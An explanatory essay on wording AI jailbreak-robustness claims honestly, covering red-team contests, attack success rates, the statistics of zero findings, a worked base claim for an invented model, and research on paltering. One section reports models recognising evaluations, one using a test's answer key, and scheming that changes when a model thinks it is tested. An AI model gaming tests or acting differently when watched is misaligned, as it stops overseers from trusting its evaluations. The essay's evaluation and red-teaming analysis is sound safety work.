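# Stating one AI safety claim honestly to engineers, regulators, auditors and users

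## What a robustness claim says and who relies on it

A robustness claim is a statement about how well an AI system keeps behaving as intended when someone tries to make it fail. Companies that build large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, publish these claims when they release a model, because a model that can help a programmer fix a security hole can also help a criminal exploit one. The claim is often a single sentence, such as "no universal jailbreak was found in testing." A jailbreak is a prompting method that gets past a model's safeguards, and a universal jailbreak is a single method that works across a wide range of prohibited requests.

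Four readers can take that sentence in four different ways. An engineer who wants to build a product on the model may conclude that the testers never broke it. A government regulator may conclude that nobody will ever break it. A customer who doesn't know the word "jailbreak" may conclude only that the product is safe. An auditor, whose job is to check claims, will probably take it to mean that some people looked for a certain kind of flaw for some length of time and did not find one. Only the auditor's reading follows from the words. The engineer's reading can be false even when the sentence is true. For example, Anthropic reported in its *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Fable 5 that a public contest with about 100,000 attempts had produced no universal jailbreak, but that two jailbreaks had each worked on a single task.

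Claims like this appear mainly in model cards and system cards, documents in which a developer reports a model's intended use, tests and limits. A system card also covers the safeguards around the model. Engineers, officials, outside researchers and reporters all use these documents, but few can read one in full, and many people will see the claim only in an excerpt or summary. The Fable 5 card is 319 pages long, and the software developer Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, shared with his readers a passage that someone else had found in it. OpenAI published a short safety overview alongside the full card for GPT-6 Astra, describing the model as "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios" than its predecessor.

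### The words in the claim

Most of these terms have counterparts in a pharmacy, which also sells products that help most customers but could cause harm if misused.

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model from giving prohibited help. AI developers layer several, as the pharmacy does with the pharmacist's training, a till that blocks certain sales, and a clerk who checks the records at the end of the month. For Fable 5, Anthropic combines access controls, safety training, monitoring after the fact and classifiers, which are separate AI systems that, like the till, screen requests or answers and block those they judge harmful. Classifiers can block harmless requests or miss harmful ones, and the developer can choose which error to make more often. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably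 harmless so that fewer harmful ones would get through, as a pharmacy does if it demands identification for cough syrup.

A jailbreak is like a forged prescription at a pharmacy. A narrow jailbreak, which works on only a few requests, is like a forged prescription for one medicine. A universal jailbreak is like a stolen prescription pad, which can be used to get any medicine the pharmacy stocks.

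The line between a narrow and a universal method depends on who is testing. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on Anthropic's classifiers, describes a protocol in which testers had eight target questions. A method counted as universal only if it drew detailed answers to all eight, each scoring at least half as high as an unguarded model's answer. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit that tests models independently, set the threshold in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) at more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. In the Fable 5 card, Anthropic wrote of methods that unblock "most or all cyber tasks". A method that worked on seven questions out of eight would be universal at FAR.AI's threshold but not under the eight-question protocol. A stricter definition of "universal" makes it easier for a developer to report truthfully that nobody found a universal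 method.

Red-teaming is testing in which people or programs deliberately try to make the system fail. The pharmacy would hire actors to come in with forged prescriptions. If 4 of 200 actors leave with a medicine they should not have, the attack success rate is 2%: the share of attempts, in a stated test, that obtained prohibited help. OpenAI gives a figure of this sort from the other side. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so at most 8.5% and 41% of requests got help. At the far end of the range, FAR.AI reported in *Security Stress Test* (2026) that low-skill attackers succeeded against the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro 98 to 100% of the time in every domain it tried. (These are different tests, and the figures do not belong on one scale.)

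A low attack success rate does not rule out a universal jailbreak. If one of 200 test attempts uses a universal jailbreak and the other 199 fail, the rate is only 0.5%, yet anyone with that jailbreak can get the model to answer every request it is meant to refuse. A high rate does not show that a universal jailbreak exists, because the successes may come from many small tricks that each work for only one request.

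Both measures depend on the threat model, which is the attacker's assumed skill, access, time and goal. A pharmacy that tests its checks with actors posing as bored teenagers learns little about whether those checks would stop an organised gang with an accomplice on the staff. In Anthropic's public contest, participants could not connect their own programs to the model, which ruled out highly automated attacks, and could not return to an earlier point in a conversation after a classifier blocked them. Anthropic listed both restrictions as limits on its confidence. FAR.AI assumed a low-effort attacker for its headline figures, but added that expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold for some models.

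### What happened, what will happen, and whether it is safe enough

People often confuse records, forecasts and decisions about AI models, partly because developers tend to print them close together. At a pharmacy, "Nobody got a forged prescription past us in March" is a record, "Nobody will in April" is a forecast, and "The shop may stay open" is a decision. The robustness section of the Fable 5 card contains all three kinds of statement within a few pages.

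The test result is that about 100,000 attempts had produced two task-specific jailbreaks and no universal one by June 5, 2026. If the logs are right, this will stay true whatever happens to the model afterwards.

The prediction is that the classifiers should "hold up for several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". That can turn out wrong. To get to it from the count, a reader has to assume that future attackers will resemble the contestants, that their methods will not improve much, and that the product on sale is the thing that was under attack. The last assumption is weaker here than it looks. Contestants in the public contest were attacking an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, fitted with safeguards that Anthropic called similar but not identical to those of Fable 5. A private contest did use Fable 5 itself, and drew 2,000 submissions and no successful jailbreak. (How much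 a run of failed attempts can tell anyone about the next attempt is a statistical question with a fairly exact answer.)

The judgement of acceptability is Anthropic's statement that testing was essential to validating that Fable 5 was "safe enough to make generally available". No number of attempts can settle that alone, because it depends on how much damage a successful attacker could do, what everyone else gains from having the model, and who has the right to weigh the two. Someone could accept both the count and the prediction and still think the release was a mistake. Within days of the release, the US Commerce Department made its own judgement and barred foreign nationals from using the model, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank.

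A short text can keep these separate. In July 2026 FAR.AI reported that it had found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol within the scope of its testing. It estimated that an attacker using its tools would likely have to spend more than $14,000 to find one, if one exists. It added that this was only evidence that the models had withstood the particular attacks it ran, "not a certificate of safety".

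### The decisions that hang on it

The engineer decides whether to build on the model and what protection to add. That decision depends largely on whether the testers examined the configuration the engineer will use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives results for plainly harmful requests, with no jailbreak attempted, in two settings. Through the programming interface that engineers build on, with no standing instructions from a developer, the model gave a harmless response 94.67% of the time. In Anthropic's consumer app, which supplies such instructions, the figure was 99.53%. The model therefore failed about eleven times as often in the engineer's setting. Both figures leave out the extra safeguards Anthropic runs in production, so neither is the rate a real product would show, but an engineer who used the app's figure for a product without those instructions would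 be badly misled. The engineer also has to consider the opposite error, because a classifier that blocks harmless requests leaves customers without answers.

A regulator has to decide whether to permit a model, restrict it or step in after something has gone wrong. To do that, the regulator needs to know how serious a jailbreak is, not just that one exists, because somebody nearly always finds one. Anthropic conceded in June 2026 that the industry had no agreed way of describing severity, which left governments with no agreed standard for when to act. The regulator also has to consider other models, because an attacker whom one model refuses can try the next. Even a true and carefully worded claim about the best-defended model is of little use in judging that risk. FAR.AI found that $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every domain FAR.AI tested.

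The auditor decides whether to vouch for a claim that someone else wrote, and some parts of it are much easier to vouch for than others. An auditor can confirm the number of attempts from a log, but hours of effort are harder to confirm. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) estimated that testers spent 4,720 hours on an earlier public test, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417, and warned that relying on testers' own reports might have inflated the estimate. An auditor also has to notice when the wording changes. Anthropic's headline statement in the Fable 5.1 card shifted from universal jailbreaks to a narrower category, saying that the company had "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak", meaning one that is universal, easy to find and easy to turn into an attack. A universal jailbreak that only specialists could discover might not count under that description.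 The same card also includes the older kind of statement, which an auditor would have to check separately, from an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, that found no universal jailbreak in roughly 74 hours and over 6,500 requests.

Users have to decide what to trust the system with, such as a medical question, a contract or a teenager's homework. The sentence about universal jailbreaks helps them less than it helps any other reader, because it concerns what strangers can extract from the model and has no bearing on whether the model's answers are correct. It also covers less misuse than it seems to. Anthropic lists fraud and scams without a malware element as outside the scope of Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers, and scams are probably the kind of misuse an ordinary person is most likely to encounter.

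### Why every honest claim is one of degree

No developer can currently offer a model that resists every jailbreak, because safeguards are learned from examples rather than written as a complete rule for which requests are harmful. A classifier works out a boundary between the harmful and harmless requests it is shown, and the model learns to refuse in much the same way. As CNAS explains, better examples sharpen the boundary, but no model generalises perfectly from the examples it has seen, so some requests will always fall on the wrong side. Attackers can search for those requests. The developer can catch more of them by moving the boundary outward, but this also blocks more legitimate work, and at the extreme the model would refuse everyone.

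The record so far fits this account. Davies leads red-teaming at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before and after release. In *State of Jailbreaks* (December 2025), he said his team had found universal jailbreaks for every model it had tried. According to CNAS, the institute found one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours in April 2026. Anthropic wrote in June that it suspected perfect resistance was not currently possible for any provider.

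Some models are much harder to break than others, so robustness claims are not empty. Davies compared two models released six months apart. An attack that was already public broke the first in about 10 minutes, while breaking the second took his team more than seven hours. He found a gap nearly as wide within a single model. Obtaining help with biological misuse, where the developer had invested in defences, took around 5 hours, while obtaining other harmful material took about 10 minutes. This is one reason outsiders get contradictory impressions. A system card can report strong resistance in the defended area while people on social media post harmful output from an undefended one, and both can be accurate.

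One can honestly claim that one model is harder to break than another, or that a model withstood a particular kind of attacker for a certain number of hours in a particular area. The claim also needs a date, since Davies has seen attackers become more sophisticated each time defenders made progress. The UK institute's testers took a few hours to get Fable 5 to answer single cyberoffensive questions, and about two more days to get partway into longer tasks. In the statement Anthropic printed in the card, the institute warned readers not to use those times to compare the model's robustness with that of others, because the testing window was short and the testers spent part of it adapting their methods to a new kind of task.

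## Writing the full claim before shortening it

When a claim has to fit in a headline, editors first cut sentences like the UK institute's warning about its short testing window. Nobody can cut that warning sensibly, or notice later that it is missing, unless a full version of the claim exists. This written version, called the base claim, includes the scope, evidence and uncertainty, and every shorter version comes from it. It may run to a page, and perhaps only its writer and an auditor will read all of it.

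A summary written without those details in view can contain very little information. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol", based on internal and external testing. The sentence names two systems and a property, but gives no rate, attacker or date. OpenAI published refusal rates for both models, but someone who reads only the summary won't see them.

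A base claim has ten fields, in this order:

1. System and version: the exact model, and the safeguards running around it.
2. Property: what the system should keep doing, and what counts as a failure.
3. Threat model: the kind of attacker the test assumed.
4. Test design: how many attempts, on which requests, by whom, and who or what marked the answers.
5. Result: the raw counts.
6. Uncertainty: the range of true values that the counts leave open.
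7. Strength of knowledge: a judgement of how good the evidence behind the numbers is.
8. Exclusions: what the test did not cover.
9. Date: when testing ended.
10. Voiding conditions: the changes after which nobody should rely on the claim.

A short version can drop some of these, provided the omission does not mislead its reader.

### The system, the attacker and the test

Suppose a company is about to release a model called Alder 2.1. The company, the model and all the numbers about them are invented. The company sells access through an API, with one classifier screening requests and answers. The claim is about this whole combination at a particular classifier setting, because the same model with the classifier off would be easier to break. It also includes the surrounding software, because Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that ordinary infrastructure bugs can act as jailbreaks,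 however good the classifiers are.

The property is that Alder 2.1 refuses to help anyone break into computer systems. Someone has to decide what counts as help, and the number of failures depends on that decision. Trajectory Labs attacked Fable 5.1 and reported 11 candidate breaks. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and concluded that its policy allowed the requests Fable 5.1 had answered. Four of the sessions still ended in a working exploit, a program that takes advantage of a security flaw, though Fable 5.1 did not produce any of them alone. The number of breaks is therefore 11, four or zero, depending on the definition. Policies also change between versions. Fable 5.1 lets users search source code for vulnerabilities, which Fable 5's safeguards often blocked, so a transcript that counted as a failure in June might not have counted in September.

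The definition also has to say how good the help must be. *Constitutional Classifiers++* measured how well Claude Opus 4 answered hard science questions under two jailbreak methods, and its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and to 32.3% with the other. So an attacker can get past the safeguards but be left with a much worse assistant. Alder's company uses the paper's rule, which counts an answer as a success if it is at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

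For the main test, the company assumes an attacker with an ordinary paid account who uses jailbreak methods already in circulation and can't see how the safeguards work. It writes 300 prohibited requests in English and makes 10 attempts on each, 3,000 in all. An AI model grades the answers. Separately, 20 hired experts spend 30 hours each looking for a universal jailbreak, which the company defines as a single method that works on more than half of the 300 requests.

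The full claim should give the version of the test as well as the version of the model. Before reporting on Fable 5.1, Anthropic removed two tasks from its automated attack test, added seven and switched to a newer grader. It then reran the test on its older models because their earlier scores were no longer comparable with the new ones.

### From 12 successes to a rate

Twelve of the 3,000 attempts on Alder succeed, which is 0.4%. A second run of the test would probably give a slightly different number. This uncertainty is usually given as a 95% interval, here about 0.21% to 0.70%. If the true rate were below 0.21%, a test of this size would produce 12 or more successes less than 2.5% of the time. If it were above 0.70%, the test would produce 12 or fewer successes less than 2.5% of the time.

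The grader also catches only 80% of true successes, so the 12 it found suggest about 15 real ones (12 divided by 0.8). This raises the rate to 0.5% and the interval to about 0.26% to 0.87%. The correction assumes that all 12 were genuine, but some graders overcount. Anthropic describes its marking of harmful requests as deliberately conservative, so that it sees more kinds of possible failure. With a grader like that, the rate might need to be corrected downward.

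The 80% is also an estimate. The company could hardly get it from the 3,000 attempts, because someone would have to read nearly all of the 2,988 answers marked safe to find about three missed successes. It would more likely run the grader on a separate set of answers already known to be harmful. If that set held 50 answers and the grader caught 40, the true catch rate could plausibly be between 66% and 90%, and the corrected rate between 0.44% and 0.60%, before allowing for chance variation in the 12 successes the grader found. The base claim should therefore give both the raw 0.4%, which an auditor can check against the log, and the corrected 0.5%.

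Attackers rarely stop after one attempt. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, so that the outcome of one has no bearing on the next, the probability that k attempts all fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times. The chance of at least one success is whatever remains:

1 − (1 − p)^k

At p = 0.4%, the chance of at least one success is about 4% in 10 tries, 33% in 100 and 98% in 1,000. Hundreds of tries are plausible. Anthropic's automated attacker gets up to 400 calls to the model, and 400 independent tries at 0.4% would give an 80% chance of success. Across the original interval for p, the chance of success in 100 tries ranges from 19% to 50%.

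Alder's attempts are not independent. The 12 successes fall on only 9 of the 300 requests. If every attempt had the same chance of success, 12 successes would nearly always fall on 11 or 12 different requests, and on 9 or fewer only about once in 2,000 tests. Attempts must therefore be more likely to succeed on some requests than on others. In the company's test, at least one attempt succeeded on 3% of requests, and on those nine requests, 12 of 90 attempts succeeded, or about 13%.

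This means that the value of 100 tries depends on how the attacker spends them:

| How the attacker spends 100 tries | Chance of at least one success |
| --- | --- |
| One try on each of 100 requests | about 33% |
| Ten tries on each of 10 requests | about 26% |
| All 100 on one request chosen at random | about 3%, if only those nine requests are weak |
| All 100 on one of the nine weak requests | nearly 100% |

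So the formula works reasonably well for an attacker who will take any prohibited help they can get, but badly for one who wants something specific. The second attacker will probably fail unless their request is one of the weak ones, in which case five tries give about an even chance of success. The 3% could easily be too low, because ten failures in a row are weak evidence about a single request. A request that works 20% of the time would still fail ten times in a row about one time in nine.

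Clustering also makes the 95% interval too narrow, because ten attempts on the same request provide less evidence than ten attempts on different requests. The interval should be roughly 20 to 40% wider, depending on how the 12 successes were spread over the nine requests.

### What a zero can rule out

Twenty experts each spent 30 hours attacking Alder, and none found a universal jailbreak. This doesn't prove that there isn't one, although "600 hours of expert attack without a universal jailbreak" sounds close to proof. Suppose a share q of all such experts would find one in 30 hours. The chance that 20 experts picked at random all fail is (1 − q)^20, which is 5% when q is about 14% and lower when q is higher. The 95% upper bound on the share of such experts who would succeed is therefore about 14%.

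The rule of three gives nearly the same answer. If an event never occurs in n independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its probability q is about 3/n, which here is 3/20, or 15%. The rule works because (1 − q)^n is close to e^(−qn) when q is small, and e^(−qn) falls to 5% when qn is about 3.

The calculation doesn't use the 600 hours. If one person had spent all 600, the upper bound on the share of experts who could succeed in that time would be 95%, which is almost uninformative. If 200 people had spent three hours each, the bound would be 1.5%, but only for attackers who give up after three hours. To bring it down to 1% for 30-hour attackers, the company would need 299 experts and nearly 9,000 hours. A test can also easily find nothing when the danger is real. If one expert in 20 could break Alder, a test with 20 experts would still find nothing 36% of the time.

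The bound also doesn't cover anyone who keeps going past 30 hours. If the chance of a breakthrough were the same in every hour, the same result of zero successes would be consistent with up to 63% of experts succeeding within 200 hours. The chance per hour probably isn't constant, and it could rise as people learn how the system behaves.

For example, *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes how Anthropic had outside testers attack four versions of its safeguards, looking for a way to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic paid up to $35,000 for a success.

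| Safeguards | Queries by testers | Attacks that answered more than five of the eight questions | Attacks that answered all eight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Last generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| Single classifier reading requests and answers together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The headline result, that testers found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,700 hours (Anthropic estimated 1,736 from its server logs), is for the final version. This result depends on how "universal jailbreak" is defined. One attack, which took 30 hours to find, got answers to more than five of the eight questions. The paper calls this a high-risk vulnerability, not a universal jailbreak. But a footnote near the start defines universal jailbreaks as those that work on a majority of target questions. Six out of eight is a majority,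 so the testers did find one by that definition.

The row above it is a better example of why a zero doesn't rule out a universal jailbreak. Participants in the paid programme sent 569,000 queries to the two-classifier system and never got all eight answers. Expert testers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, though they needed considerable effort and automated tools. The one attack that got every answer past the single classifier took 100 hours to develop, so a test that gave each expert 30 hours might well have missed it.

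The paper concludes that the final version is the most robust of the four, which is probably right, but the counts are small. At the last generation's rate, 198,000 queries would turn up between three and four high-risk attacks on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The evidence that the final version beats the two-classifier system is weaker, because at that system's rate the same number of queries would turn up one or none 48% of the time. Anthropic also changed some of the questions and rewards between the earlier and later tests. The paper gives hours and queries but not the number of testers, so a reader can't work out the bound that the 20 experts gave for Alder.

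The UK AI Security Institute measures how long its own experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, explains the difference Davies described between a model that took 10 minutes to jailbreak and one that took more than seven hours. Both tests concerned biological misuse. The testers broke the older model with a method that was already public, but had to invent a new one for the later model. More recent times, for GPT-5.5 and Fable 5, have also been hours or days.

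Davies calls this "a pretty rough metric". It records the effort of one skilled team that gets better with practice, so the team's seven-hour result in 2025 and its six-hour result for GPT-5.5 in 2026 can't be ranked against each other. The institute expects a novice to need far longer. It also cautions that it measures success by whether the model complied, not by whether the information was accurate or a novice could use it.

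Still, a time-to-jailbreak figure proves that a jailbreak exists, while a result of zero can't rule one out. In February 2026, a month after Anthropic's paper, the UK AI Security Institute, which had already broken every system it had tested, announced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Given that record, the sensible starting assumption is that Alder has a universal jailbreak, and the experts' failure to find one is evidence of how hard it is to find. A zero is most useful when reported with a price or a time. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* does this with its $14,000 estimate for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI attacked four models under identical conditions, so it could also report that the cost of breaking them varied more than a hundredfold.

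### From the test to real use

All of this arithmetic is about the test. Applying it to customers and criminals requires the same assumptions about attackers and the product on sale as with Fable 5, plus the assumption that the model behaves the same way outside the test.

The 3,000 attempts on Alder used methods that existed in the month of the test, but a real attacker can watch what the system refuses, change approach and share whatever works. Once someone publishes a working method, the 0.4% success rate no longer describes the next person's chance of success. *Constitutional Classifiers++* warns that developers who rely only on automated tests may fit their defences to those tests, and recommends regular attacks by people as well. The experts' zero is therefore better evidence about determined attackers than the 0.4%, even though it comes from only 20 people.

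Models can also recognise that someone is testing them. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had guessed which web research test it was taking, then found and used the answer key. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt et al., 2026) collects this and other cases. Anthropic examined a model's internal activity and found signs of test recognition in about 26% of problems in a software engineering benchmark and 16% in a test of destructive coding, but in under 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share. In about 9% of transcripts from one test, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that it suspected it was being tested. For GPT-6 Astra, the evaluation firm Apollo Research reported a figure of 41.1% at high reasoning effort, according to the trade outlet Forkast. These figures come from different methods and tests, so they don't form a trend.

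A model can recognise a test without behaving differently in it. The best evidence that recognition can change behaviour comes from work by OpenAI and Apollo on scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not give it. The model took more covert actions when the researchers suppressed its reasoning about being in a test, and fewer when they introduced such reasoning. If a similar effect applied to harmful requests, Alder would refuse more often in the company's tests than it does for customers.

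Vishwarupe and colleagues call this gap the evaluation differential. They define it as a model's average score on some behaviour in test-like settings minus its average score on the same tasks in settings that resemble ordinary use. They prove that no single average can reveal it. For example, a model that misbehaves half the time in both settings and a model that always misbehaves in one setting and never in the other both score 50% when the two settings are weighted equally. Running the test more times does not help, because the averages stay the same.

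Their proposal, from May 2026, is to restrict each claim according to its logical form. Four statements about Alder show how it works.

"Alder gave prohibited help in 12 of 3,000 test attempts" remains true however much the test differs from ordinary use, because it describes only what happened under the stated conditions. "About 0.4% of attempts succeed" is less well supported as a statement about ordinary use. If the company knows whether the success rate in ordinary use is higher or lower than in the test, it can still use the test result as a lower or upper limit.

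The claim "Fewer than 1% of attempts succeed in ordinary use" could be false. The test rate is 0.4%, so the real rate would exceed the 1% limit if it were more than 0.6 percentage points higher. In the paper's example, a model schemes in 5% of test runs, which is under the 10% limit, but in 25% of real use, because the test suppresses the behaviour.

The last statement is "Experts would not find a universal jailbreak in the product as customers use it." The paper would probably class this as undetermined, because it lists custom-built red-team scenarios as a typical case where nobody can construct an everyday version of the task for comparison.

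To sort claims this way, an auditor reruns the test under conditions that look like ordinary use, then removes suspected signs that it is a test, one at a time, to see which change the model's behaviour. The auditor prints the original claim beside the restricted one, with the reason for the difference. The minimum report includes the model version, the date of access, the settings, the number of queries and any cases left out. This list overlaps heavily with the ten fields of a base claim.

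The method has seen little use. Vishwarupe and colleagues applied it to published incidents and took no new measurements. They also acknowledge that a developer who alone decides what "ordinary use" looks like could write restricted claims to justify whatever it already meant to do. Jailbreaks add a further complication because attackers choose how their requests look. If Alder is more careless when a conversation seems ordinary, attackers will make theirs seem ordinary. An average over typical customers would then understate the danger, so the company should test the setting where the model is weakest.

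The assumption that the product is still the one the company tested is the hardest to notice when it fails. A company might loosen a classifier after complaints about blocked work, add a tool, or update the model without changing its name. When Anthropic reduced false alarms in Fable 5.1, it reran its automated attack on both Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 and found them about equally robust. Without such a rerun, the old figure applies only to the earlier version, so the base claim lists the conditions that would void it as well as a date.

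### How good the evidence is

The 95% interval for Alder covers luck in which attempts succeeded, but not the possibility that the model recognised the test or that the 300 requests were a poor sample of what criminals want. Risk scientists distinguish chance variation, which never goes away entirely, from lack of knowledge, which more study can reduce, and a precise-looking interval can hide how much of the latter remains.

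In *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue that AI testing should adopt the practice of stating the strength of knowledge beside a probability. This is a judgement of whether the evidence behind the probability is strong, moderate or weak, based on the methods, the data, the main assumptions and other relevant research. They report some consensus among risk researchers that a probability paired with this judgement is more informative, more trustworthy and easier to justify than one paired with other statements of uncertainty, but they add that the best way to communicate risk remains an open question.

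The rating describes how strong the knowledge behind the claim is, not how good the work was. It helps a decision-maker choose whether to act now or pay for more evidence. A careful team with little data should report weak knowledge, and its assessment may still be better than one with plenty of data and hidden assumptions. If a company thinks a low rating makes it look careless, it will be tempted to inflate the rating, which makes the rating useless.

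Current fairness testing of AI hiring tools, which Wilson and colleagues examined, falls well short of this. Only one of 21 common measures could express uncertainty as a probability, and 75% of the time researchers reported results without estimating how much they might vary. Jailbreak testing may be better or worse, but the same omission is easy to make there.

An assessor can also give a range of probabilities instead of a single one. Wilson and colleagues use the example of a model that might produce false information. Instead of saying 40%, an assessor could say between 25% and 50%, or between the chance of two heads in two coin flips and the chance of one head in one flip. The range expresses a belief given the available knowledge, so a reader should not mistake it for a 95% interval calculated from a count.

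Alder needs more than one rating, because a single "moderate" would be too low for the counts and too high for the forecast about real use. Knowledge of the counts is strong, because anyone with the log can check them. It is moderate at best for the rate among similar attackers in real use, since the company never compared the model's behaviour inside and outside the test. It is weak for attackers with months to spare or with methods nobody has invented yet.

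### The finished claim

With all ten fields filled in, the base claim for Alder reads as follows:

> Alder 2.1, reached through its programming interface with the classifier at its release setting, refuses most requests for help with breaking into computer systems. The company tested it against attackers who have an ordinary paid account and use jailbreak methods already in circulation. The company made 3,000 attempts in English, 10 on each of 300 prohibited requests, and an automatic grader counted an answer as a success if it was at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. Twelve attempts (0.4%) succeeded, on 9 of the requests (3%). The 95% interval for the share of attempts that succeed is 0.21% to 0.70%, which is somewhat too narrow because the successes clustered. The grader catches about 80% of true successes, so the corrected rate is about 0.5%. At the uncorrected rate, an attacker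 who tries 100 different requests once each has about a one-in-three chance of at least one success. Twenty experts also spent 30 hours each looking for a single method that works on more than half of the requests, and none found one, but up to about 14% of such experts might still succeed in the same time. The evidence for these counts is strong, but the evidence that the rate would hold for similar attackers in real use is moderate, because the company has not checked whether the model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. The evidence about more patient or inventive attackers is weak. The test did not cover other languages, other kinds of harm, or versions of the model without the classifier. Testing ended on 23 October 2026, and the claim lapses on 23 April 2027, or earlier if the company changes the model, the classifier or its setting, or if anyone publishes a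 jailbreak that works on Alder 2.1.

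## What honesty requires when readers differ

Alder's base claim is about 300 words long, but most people who hear of Alder will get only a sentence or two. Whoever writes those sentences has to leave out nearly everything, so leaving things out can't be dishonest in itself. It becomes dishonest when it leaves the reader believing something the full claim would have corrected.

### Lying, paltering and simplifying

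Suppose a customer asks the company whether anyone got past Alder's safeguards in testing. An employee who answers "No, nobody did" is lying, because 12 attempts succeeded. Answering "Twenty experts attacked it for 600 hours and none found a universal jailbreak" is truthful, but will probably leave the customer with the same false belief. The answer "Yes, in roughly 1 attempt in 200" omits the interval, the grader's error rate and other details, but it gives the customer a fairly accurate understanding.

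*Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) would call the answer about the experts a palter, a true statement made to create a false impression. The paper distinguishes this from a lie of omission, in which the speaker does not correct the listener's mistaken belief. If the customer had said "so nobody broke it" and the employee had not corrected them, that would have been a lie of omission.

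Palters are tempting because they feel more honest than lies. In one experiment, 550 people recruited online imagined selling a used car that had twice failed to start, and a buyer asked whether it had ever had problems. Telling the truth gave them a 30% chance of a sale and a $1 bonus. One group could instead raise the chance to 80% by lying that the car had never had problems. The other group could raise it to 60% by paltering, saying that the car had started without trouble in freezing weather the week before. Lying gave the better chance of a bonus, but only 55% of those who could lie did so, compared with 71% of those who could palter.

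Another experiment measured the effect on the listener. Eighty students each played the owner of some land and negotiated face to face with a buyer who was secretly working for the researchers. The land was worth far more for commercial use, which the buyer intended, and the researchers prompted the students to ask about the buyer's plans. Some buyers told the truth, and some falsely said they planned to build homes. Others replied that they had only ever developed residential property, which was true within the exercise.

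| Buyer's answer | Sellers who expected commercial use | Lowest price sellers would accept, on average | Buyer's honesty out of 7, once sellers knew the truth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Truth | 92% | $53.6 million | 6.0 |
| Palter | 8% | $46.5 million | 3.0 |
| Lie | 3% | $45.2 million | 2.3 |

The palter misled nearly as many sellers as the lie and did similar damage to the buyer's reputation. None of the differences between the two was statistically significant, though with 80 participants the experiment could easily have missed a modest one. In further experiments, palterers thought their conduct more ethical than their targets did, and people judged a palter more harshly when it was a response to a direct question.

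Rogers and colleagues also surveyed 184 executives. Of these, 52% said they paltered in at least some of their negotiations, and 21% said they lied outright. This survey deserves less weight than the experiments. Harvard later found Francesca Gino, a co-author, responsible for research misconduct in other papers, which she denies. On Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a web page where her co-authors record who handled the paper's data, three of her four co-authors say the survey is the only study for which she helped collect data.

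An AI company that palters probably runs a higher risk of exposure than a buyer haggling over land, because its own system card may contain the facts that its announcement left out. It also has less of an excuse. Some philosophers consider misleading people less serious than lying to them, because the listener is partly responsible for drawing the false conclusion. John (2018), in *Scientific deceit*, argues that this makes no sense when experts address non-experts, who can't be expected to spot the trick. A customer who doesn't know that "universal" has a technical meaning has no chance of noticing what the sentence about the 600 hours omits. (Consumer law also looks past literal truth to the impression a claim leaves.)

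A company can also mislead through a series of statements that are each harmless alone. In John's example, an epidemiologist announces one day that a study of a vaccine found no side effects, the next day that a second study found none, and on the third day that there is no plausible way the vaccine could cause them. All of this is true, but she never mentions the animal studies that did find side effects. Drug companies have done this on a large scale. Of 96 studies of the antidepressant sertraline, the manufacturer, Pfizer, ultimately funded and controlled 55. All 55 were favourable, while the other 41 were far more mixed. An AI developer would mislead in the same way if it announced every test its model passed and didn't mention the rest.

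Whether a simplification is harmless depends on who reads it. "Roughly 1 in 200" is fine for the customer. But an auditor who checked the log would find 12 successes in 3,000 attempts, or 1 in 250, and would need to know that the company had raised its estimate to account for successes its grader missed.

### Choosing what to keep

Keohane, Lane and Oppenheimer (2014), in *The ethics of scientific communication under uncertainty*, propose five principles for scientists addressing policymakers and the public: honesty, precision, relevance to the audience, transparency about the process, and stating how uncertain the conclusions are. They regard some of these as important in themselves and others as means to an end, which a scientist may trade off against each other as long as the choice is principled.

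Their case is the fourth major report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Its sea level projections were incomplete because scientists were unsure how much the disintegration of the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets might add, and some readers could have underestimated the risk. Alder's 0.4% could mislead in the same way if someone quotes it without the rest of the claim. The figure is precise, but it covers only jailbreak methods already in circulation, and the company knows little about attackers who invent their own.

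In *Assuring AI safety*, Kaas and Habli (2024) try to work out how much each listener needs to be told, using the philosopher Paul Grice's rules of conversation. Grice says cooperative speakers give as much information as the exchange requires and no more, don't say what they believe to be false or lack evidence for, stay relevant, and speak clearly. Kaas and Habli consider relevance the most important of these rules. Their example is an AI system that predicts when a hospital patient can come off a ventilator. The developer gives a clinician and a regulator short, honest answers, each of which would be of little use to the other listener. When the clinician asks what the system looks at, the developer mentions the patient's level of sedation and the type of ventilation. When the regulator asks why the inputs include ethnicity, gender and age, the developer explains that these have almost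 no effect on the predictions, but admits that nobody has trained a version without them for comparison.

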